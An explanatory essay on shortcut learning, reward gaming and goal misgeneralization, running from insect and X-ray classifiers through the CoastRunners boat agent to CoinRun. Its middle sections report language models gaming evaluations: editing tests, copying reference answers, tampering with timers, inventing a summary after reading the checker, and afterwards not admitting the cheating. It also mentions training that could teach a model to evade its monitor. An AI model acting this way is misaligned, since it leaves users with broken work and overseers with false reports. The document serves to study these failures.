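The closest real counterpart to the tank story comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose account Branwen quotes. His group wanted to recognise 54 classes of insects, which it kept in vials of alcohol sorted by class into boxes. Student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day, so each class acquired its own pattern of bubbles. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's answer, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He concluded that researchers should always randomise the order of their photographs, even if they do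 not know what they are controlling for.

Dietterich gives no accuracy figures and is writing from memory, but he was describing his own project and had nothing to gain from the story. Branwen also lists a competition to identify fish from photographs taken on boats. Gidi Shperber found that a standard network solved the problem almost at once, because the species could be predicted from the boat, but then failed on the organisers' validation photographs.

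The stakes are higher in medicine. Geirhos and colleagues summarise a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

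A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two hospitals each supply X-rays of 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have pneumonia at the first hospital and 20 at the second. A program that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at the first a high risk and every patient at the second a low one. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without at random from the two hospitals combined, the program ranks the one with pneumonia higher 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Radiology researchers often report this measure, known as the AUC. Within either hospital the program's AUC is 50%, no better than guessing, because all the patients there receive the same score.

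Researchers have since found many other possible shortcuts in medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the make of an MRI scanner, surgical markings on skin, and left and right markers on X-rays, and notes that networks can also exploit cues that people cannot see. The evidence varies from case to case. Winkler and colleagues found in 2019 that purple ink on the skin made a commercial classifier more likely to judge a mole malignant. Branwen points out that doctors mark the moles that worry them, so the ink is informative and may improve predictions wherever doctors keep using it.

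People can also easily mistake information that a model contains for information that it relies on. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns against this and describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a model for images of tissue. UNI's output could be used to predict which hospital an image came from, with an AUC of 0.948. Zhang applied a procedure that lowered this figure to 0.579, close to guessing, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. UNI had encoded the hospital, but its ability to detect disease barely depended on it. The pneumonia classifier is a stronger case because its performance dropped at new hospitals.

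Researchers can test for a shortcut more directly by editing an image to change only the suspected cue. *RoentMod* (2025) does this with real chest X-rays. Its results suggest that modern models trained to detect many conditions at once may also take shortcuts, possibly by using one condition as a sign of another that often accompanies it.

### How common and how serious the problem is

Branwen accepts that such failures happen but thinks people exaggerate them. If they were both common and serious, he argues, critics could name many deployed systems that had turned out to be useless, instead of relying on a legend from the 1960s. Torralba and Efros's 2011 results fit this view, because training on one collection of images and testing on another never reduced accuracy to near zero in their tests. Branwen cites later studies in which neural networks lost less accuracy, and in which the networks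 that did best on familiar images usually also did best on unfamiliar ones.

However, comparing accuracy between collections is an imprecise way to measure shortcut learning. A new collection may contain harder pictures, which would lower accuracy even for a system that used only the objects. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises this objection to a test of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. The test compared accuracy on animals in usual and unusual surroundings, but a model might also do worse on the second group because it confuses similar species.

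Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in the mistakes of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, had answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions from existing tests incorrectly. It flagged 1,717 of these mistakes as possible results of a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the researchers generated artificial pictures with and without the suspect feature, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene when the question was about the weather. They kept 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

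Those 124 cases make up 1.1% of GPT-4o's mistakes and 0.2% of all the questions. The true share is probably higher, because the search relied on GPT-4o to identify its own shortcuts. The search also missed every shortcut that led to the right answer, as most do in ordinary photographs, where people with umbrellas, for example, are usually standing in the rain.

On the 124 original questions, all 15 models did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 40.7%. The best scored 37.9%, whereas the models scored between 64% and 85% on other questions from the same tests. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, which explains part of this gap, especially for GPT-4o. But OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were not used to choose the questions, and they scored only 29.0% and 27.4%. Scores below chance suggest that the misleading feature led different models to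 the same wrong answers.

Tests from 2026 still find such errors when a picture lacks or changes something that is usually there. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a baseline model reported an absent object in 61.2% of pictures that showed only its typical background. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary pictures with versions in which something familiar was wrong, such as the number of wings on a bird. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. This was a deliberate stress test, in which the prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking what the picture showed.

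Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, tested newer models without such prompts. He generated scenes of simple objects on a flat surface and asked about their arrangement, for instance whether a cube could fit between a cylinder and a sphere. A model could answer by comparing widths in the picture, but nearby objects look larger, so this cue is sometimes wrong. Dan balanced the questions so that the cue was right exactly half the time. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all set to a low level of reasoning, scored 18 to 37 percentage points higher when the cue was right. The gap shrank to between 7 and 29 points when he excluded two kinds of question that were difficult for other reasons. The models answered 99% to 100% correctly when given the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation, so their difficulty was in working out the layout from the picture.

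The consequences of such a gap depend on how often the cue is wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% of the medium-difficulty questions correctly when the cue was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. When Dan arranged objects at random, the cues for four of the five relations were right between 82% and 99% of the time. If, for example, a cue were right 95% of the time and GPT-5.5's two scores stayed the same, its overall accuracy would be 0.95 × 96.0 + 0.05 × 61.0, or about 94%. An ordinary test would almost completely hide the 35-point gap, and an ordinary user would seldom encounter it.

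This usefulness also means that removing shortcuts can harm a model's overall performance. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on artificial pictures in which the usual cues were misleading. Its accuracy on types of shortcut it had not seen in training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but they report that its overall performance fell by 14%.

A rare error can still be serious if it affects the cases where people most need the system. Models that detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, can make this kind of error. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), the drain is a typical shortcut for these models, and researchers have found the pattern in two large public collections. A patient with a drain has already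 been diagnosed, so a model that relies on drains may score well overall but miss untreated patients. To detect this, a hospital would have to measure the model's accuracy separately on X-rays without drains.

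## What did the boat-racing agent do, and do later systems game their rewards in the same way?

Unlike the networks in the tank and husky stories, which learned a bad rule from correct labels, the boat-racing agent learned from a score that favoured the wrong behaviour. Its designers had not intended this. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the case in the company's short post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016).

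### What happened in the lagoon

OpenAI had included the game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark to test reinforcement learning systems on racing games. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they trained the agent to increase it.

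The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them again just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players. Clark and Amodei say circling earned more points than was possible by completing the course normally, so learning to race better would not have helped the agent's score.

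The post does not give the learning algorithm, the number of agents trained, how many of them ended up in the lagoon, the length of each game or the number of people included in the human average. Circling may therefore have been the usual outcome of training or a single striking result. The post is still better evidence than the tank story, because the people who ran the experiment described it themselves. It also tells us more about ordinary practice than the husky classifier does, because the result surprised them.

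### Why a better player can race worse

An example with invented numbers shows how a score can favour circling over finishing. Suppose a game lasts two minutes, and a player who spends them completing the course earns 3,000 points. In the lagoon, a lap takes ten seconds and hits three targets worth 100 points each, for a total of 300. A player who circles for the full two minutes completes twelve laps and earns 3,600 points, 20% more than the player who finishes the course.

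A clumsier agent might hit only two targets per lap and earn 12 × 200 = 2,400 points by circling, so finishing the race would score higher. The two strategies score the same when circling earns 3,000 ÷ 12 = 250 points per lap. If practice raises an agent's average from 240 points per lap to 260, its total from circling rises from 2,880 to 3,120, which is more than it would get for finishing. The agent's steering has hardly changed, but a training procedure that reliably finds the higher score will now produce an agent that never finishes. An improvement in the agent or the algorithm can therefore make the result worse for the designers.

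Training the boat-racing agent on more tracks with the same scoring rule would not necessarily help, although better photographs would have fixed the network in the tank story. The agent would learn to finish the course on tracks where no group of targets is worth circling. On the original track, circling would still earn 3,600 points, compared with 3,000 for finishing, so a capable agent could learn to circle there and finish elsewhere. A less capable agent might finish the original track too, but only because it had failed to find the higher score there.

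A different reward could change which strategy scores highest. If each target counted only once, the lagoon would be worth 300 points in total. A bonus for finishing could also work if it were large enough. A bonus of 500 points would bring the finished course to 3,500, still less than circling, while 1,000 would bring it to 4,000.

Clark and Amodei suggest remedies of this kind. An agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or people could rate its performance. It could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, such as one that gives priority to finishing. This differs from adding tracks under the same scoring rule, because the other games provide evidence of what designers usually want. They warn that this inference could go wrong too. An agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might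 infer a similarly small penalty in a setting where the stakes are higher.

The boat agent is a clear case of specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization, because the score rewarded the wrong behavior from the start and the agent circled in the same game it had trained on. There is also no sign that the agent knew its designers wanted it to finish the race and ignored their aim, which it could not have learned from the score.

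### Errors in the retellings

Some changes to the story are harmless. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a teaching text, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, whereas OpenAI labels its picture of the game as a web game. Meigs makes a more important change in *When Artificial Intelligence Goes Nuts*, writing that a player can win without crossing the finish line. Clark and Amodei claim only that the agent got a higher score. If circling had won the race, the agent would have achieved the players' usual aim by an odd route, but Clark and Amodei's complaint was that it could score highly without achieving that aim.

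Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting green blocks as a "shaping reward" that the designers gave the agent. A shaping reward is a reward for steps towards a goal, on top of the reward for reaching it. OpenAI describes the points as the game's own score and mentions no separate reward for finishing.

This difference affects how the problem can be fixed. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives every situation a number, called its potential, and at each step gives the agent a reward equal to the change in potential. In the simplest version, an agent that moves through potentials of 0, 40 and 90 and back to 0 receives 40 + 50 − 90 = 0, so going in circles adds no reward. But this method only guides an agent towards a reward that already exists, so a designer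 would first have to add a reward for finishing the race.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* lists OpenAI as both the deployer of the system and the party it harmed, and gives the timing as "post-deployment". But the agent ran in an internal experiment, and Clark and Amodei called its behaviour harmless in the context of a video game. An automatic classifier also put the entry in the same category as the tank story, for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. That category is misleading because the agent was doing what its reward encouraged. The entry's "Specification" label fits much better.

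### Do more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more?

The lap calculation suggests that they can, but one agent in one game cannot show how often they do. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the question in simulations of road traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin doses, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards, then scored them by a "true" reward that represented what the designers wanted. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation.

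In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slightly slowed the other cars. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that it never merged. In an invented example with 20 cars, merging makes them all travel at 20 metres per second. If the agent's car stays on the ramp instead, the other 19 can travel at 25, so the average speed, and with it the reward, rises to (19 × 25 + 0) ÷ 20 = 23.75, even though one car never arrives.

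More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size, much as the best strategy in the lap calculation switches at 250 points. Such jumps are hard to predict from the trend among smaller agents. The researchers tried simple detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted one, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one task.

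Their results do not show that greater capability always makes gaming worse. In four of the nine cases, the true reward did not fall. In Riverraid, for example, agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and those with larger networks flew more skilfully and also scored better in the game itself. Whether two of the other five cases count as failures depends on what one takes the true aim to be. The larger insulin agents reduced patients' medical risk, but they counted as worse because Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the true aim. In the pandemic simulation, the larger agent kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it imposed restrictions early, which the true reward penalised as politically damaging.

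Like the makers of the husky classifier, Pan and colleagues deliberately introduced the flaws, so their results cannot show how often designers write bad rewards by accident. They did find one unplanned flaw, a bug that some Riverraid agents exploited to stop the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

### Language models that game their tests

These agents, like the one in the boat race, learned a single task and had no description of its purpose. A language model can usually read the request and restate what the user wants. But developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and often reward them for results that a computer can check. In a typical exercise, the model tries to repair a program and receives a reward if the program passes a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for repairing the program, just as the score was a proxy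 for racing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this kind of gaming in OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, it occurred in about 1–2% of test cases. In one timed task, o3 interfered with how time was measured, so that it appeared very fast after doing little or no work. In another, it copied the evaluation's reference answer instead of calculating its own.

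A count like this depends on evaluators recognising each instance. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that no model can pass honestly. The researchers took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to return false for 7. A program that follows the instructions will fail that test, so any pass counts as cheating. In the main experiments, the researchers told models not to change the tests and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

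GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, still passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects in which the researchers had altered a single expected answer. When they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, GPT-5 passed 54%. On short, self-contained problems with one altered answer, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from others.

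Cheating rates also depended heavily on the instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with looser wording and 1% with the strictest. The loosest of the four prompts asked models both to follow the specification and to pass all tests, so a model could have misread what the user wanted. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers dropped the demand to pass all tests. Letting models hand the task back to a person reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the software projects from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but models then did worse on the ordinary tasks.

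Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found similar behaviour outside programming. In one of their eight settings, a customer-service model had to send every customer a link to rate it, and the researchers measured whether it withheld the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones. In another, one of the task description files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen. All the leading models they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least.

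The same researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later version gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. The researchers also note that rewarding such behaviour can lead to wider misbehaviour.

Training may have rewarded similar tricks, as the CoastRunners score rewarded circling, or it may have taught a general style of problem-solving that makes tricks easier to find. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations for the leading models because they had no access to those models' training. Part of the rise may also be due to greater skill, since some earlier versions could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

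Models can also game rewards in tasks they have never trained on. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small games that included a boat race on a three-by-three grid. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers want. Without any training on the games, leading models earned high visible rewards but did badly on the hidden measure. Training smaller models on the games did not solve the problem, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they had tried the safe one. One result looked safe because the model had misunderstood the game.

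### When cheating distorts the measurement

By June 2026, METR could no longer reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating it detected.

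| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

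METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect such rates. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

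Reward gaming can be harder to spot in a language model than in the boat race, where anyone watching could see that the agent was not racing. A reader who sees only the model's test score may have no way of knowing that the model did not do the work.

### How often newer models cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks that involved finding hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five used shortcuts or forbidden actions unprompted. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 60, too small a difference to rank them with confidence. The figures are lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

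AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training have a substantial effect. Zhong and colleagues had found that more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older, weaker one. These results, along with the cases in which Pan and colleagues saw no harm, suggest that more capable systems can use more tricks but won't necessarily do so.

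The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, tests for cheating in a different way in its benchmark CheatBench. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* explains that the researchers put a file with the finished answers into each task but did not expressly forbid its use. Some models may therefore have treated the file as a legitimate resource. Cheating rates also varied greatly with the type of task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the game tasks but in 100% of those involving complex reports and knowledge questions.

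In IT Brew's later article *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating effectively. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports newer figures from the AI security company Gray Swan, based on 25 test scenarios.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
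|---|---|---|
| AISI cybersecurity tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
| CheatBench, September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, 48.2% | Grok 4.6, 81.5% |
| CheatBench, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% | Grok, 78% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

These tests count different things, so rates in different rows can't be compared directly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. But the wide range within the last two rows shows that capable models don't inevitably cheat often. Low rates are encouraging if a model is cheating less, but it could also be hiding its cheating better. METR raised this concern about future models, and Mazeika warned that training under a monitor can teach a model to evade it.

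Language models often have the information that the boat's agent lacked. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models in the AISI tests reasoned about whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked models afterwards, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. 24tv.ua describes a CheatBench task in which a Claude Opus model failed seven times to design a protein and then found another agent's finished calculations. The model wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

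This does not establish that the models intend to deceive anyone, and AISI does not claim that they do. A model can write a sentence about a rule without that sentence much affecting what it does next. But a failure to understand the task, which might explain the boat's circling, cannot explain these cases.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested programming models on unseen problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for them in increasingly obscure places, mostly when the problems were hardest. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. The persistence of the searches fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model that inferred during the task that an answer might be available somewhere, since a model cannot predict that the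 search will fail.

### Do these systems aim at the reward?

Clark and Amodei wrote that the boat's agent put acquiring reward signals ahead of other measures of success. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the general assumption behind such descriptions in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). He argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal.

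His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In the simplest of these methods, the adjustment after an action is

Δθ = α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where θ stands for the network's weights, α sets the size of the steps, *R* is the reward that followed, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network chooses action *a* in situation *s*. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The reward determines how far the weights move, but nothing in the formula requires the finished network to represent the reward or predict it. After a high-scoring lap, training would make the same turns more likely in the same parts of the lagoon. The result could be a set of steering habits with no connection to points.

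Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. Researchers could have tested the boat-racing agent for this by letting it choose between hitting targets that no longer earned points and taking some other action that raised the score directly. Clark and Amodei report no such test, so their experiment shows what the agent learned to do from its reward, but not whether it was pursuing points, targets or neither.

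Turner disputes the common argument that training will produce reward optimizers because it selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He says it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. He also points out that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet organisms don't mainly aim to do this.

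Turner accepts that some algorithms do make reward the target. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of every situation's estimated value and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of the situations that can follow. A large reward far away eventually raises the value of every situation that leads to it, and the agent acts on those values. But the agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy only under conditions that Turner thinks real agents will not meet, such as trying every action. He also expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as many people do, without making it their main aim.

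Gwern Branwen, who investigated the tank story, disagrees with Turner. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records his argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is therefore partly about which systems Turner's argument applies to. Turner's argument is persuasive for a simple agent that learned to steer by trial and error, but much less so for a system that predicts the reward of each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest.

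Language models also complicate the argument because they have been trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner doubted that an agent early in training would have thoughts about reward that training could reinforce, but he acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed the effect of a language model's earlier training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, provide some evidence on the point. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred one way of writing a loop in Python and that OpenAI's leadership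 preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The researchers then calculated

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B,

where the leadership always prefers the opposite style. With invented numbers, a model that used style A 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second would have a gap of 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

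Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training progressed. The gap stayed comparatively flat and close to zero when the test set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, it could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. Whether it kept the promise depended strongly on whether the documents had implied that the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task.

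These findings weaken Turner's argument as it applies to language models, but do not refute it. They show that a model's beliefs about a grader can influence what it does, and that this influence can grow during training. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that follows the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification, so their test does not show that reward was the model's main aim. A high rate of cheating cannot show this by itself either, because a model could, as in their example, have learned to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit without ever reasoning about what earns reward.

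## What does it look like when a system competently pursues the wrong goal?

The boat-racing agent and the language models that cheated on their tests scored well by doing the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the reward is right and the agent earns it throughout training, but it pursues something else once the situation changes. The best-known example, and one of the first demonstrations, is Langosco and colleagues' 2022 experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

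### The coin at the end of the level

The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the researchers' intention. A program generated 100,000 levels for training, too many for the agent to rely on memorised routes. The coin was at the right-hand end of every level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere accessible. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

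Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. When they did this in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and more random placement helped further. In such a mixture, pursuing the right goal earns only slightly more reward. In an invented example, an agent that always runs to the end hits a randomly placed coin by accident in 30% of levels, averaging 3 points on them. Its average training score is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 3 = 9.86, only 1.4% below a perfect 10. Without the random levels, both goals would score exactly 10, so the reward would not favour the coin.

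Developers can also focus training on the levels where the two goals call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training based on regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's own, and reports that it helps. In the example above, the agent's regret is 0 on ordinary levels and averages 7 on the random ones, so a procedure that tries to reduce the largest regret cannot neglect the random 2%. Focusing on the levels with the lowest scores is less reliable, because some levels may offer little reward even to an agent with the right goal.

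Agents need more varied training in some games than in others to learn the intended goal. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level if the training coins were spread over its rightmost 20%. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it still went to the corner when they moved the cheese elsewhere. Even when they varied the cheese's position around the corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

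The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the CoinRun agent "ignored the coin", which is slightly too strong for the original experiment. As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents missed an invisible coin. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often, so seeing it apparently had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues, however, found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The two groups used different training algorithms and networks, so both results may be right. In both experiments, the agent mostly ran past a coin that would have earned it the full reward.

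### What the agent had learned

An agent that runs to the right-hand end could be heading for the wall, for the place where the coin used to be, or simply to the right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of its network, the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses its estimates to judge the actor's moves. In the simplest version of this method, the judgement of a move is

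*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward received, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the critic's estimates before and after the move, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Training makes a move more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images of levels with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the estimates, but they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the end wall or something near it. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Instead, the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate peaked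 just before the wall.

If the estimate fell from 8 to 5 (invented numbers) as the agent went through, the judgement would be 0 + 0.999 × 5 − 8, or about −3, using the paper's γ of 0.999. During training, this negative result would have discouraged the move, but training had ended, so nothing corrected the actor. The reward was for the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor went right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

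This result fits Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its target. The CoinRun agent contained an estimate of future reward, and its actor moved against that estimate. But the permeable wall was also new to the agent, so "move right" is only the simplest description of what it did there. Langosco and colleagues need only show that a plausible wrong goal explains the behaviour, and they do not claim to have identified the only possible one.

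### Keys, chests and colours

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the wrong goal was collecting objects rather than reaching a place. The agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so every key was useful. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

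The detour for useless keys reduced the agent's reward less than running past a coin did. With γ = 0.999, delaying the last chest by 100 steps reduces the value of its reward by about 10%, since 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90. The agent lost the whole reward only when it never opened the chest.

In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random places. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, based on 102 trials and excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

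Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the agent favoured colour over shape by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They first noticed that shrinking the picture for the network made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time, so they drew new objects in pure colours to correct this.

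A computer stores a colour picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects therefore appear in these grids:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, used in training | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

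An agent could learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel. If it used only the green channel, it would see the gem in the test but not the red line, and would go to the gem without comparing colour with shape. If the test used a green line instead, the same agent could see both objects and might choose the line.

The experiments largely fit this explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines each network's starting connections and the order of its training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. When another 100 agents had to choose between red and green lines on a black background, they split roughly evenly. The strength of an agent's preference for the green line over the red one accounted for 56%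 of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line, so other causes may also matter. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

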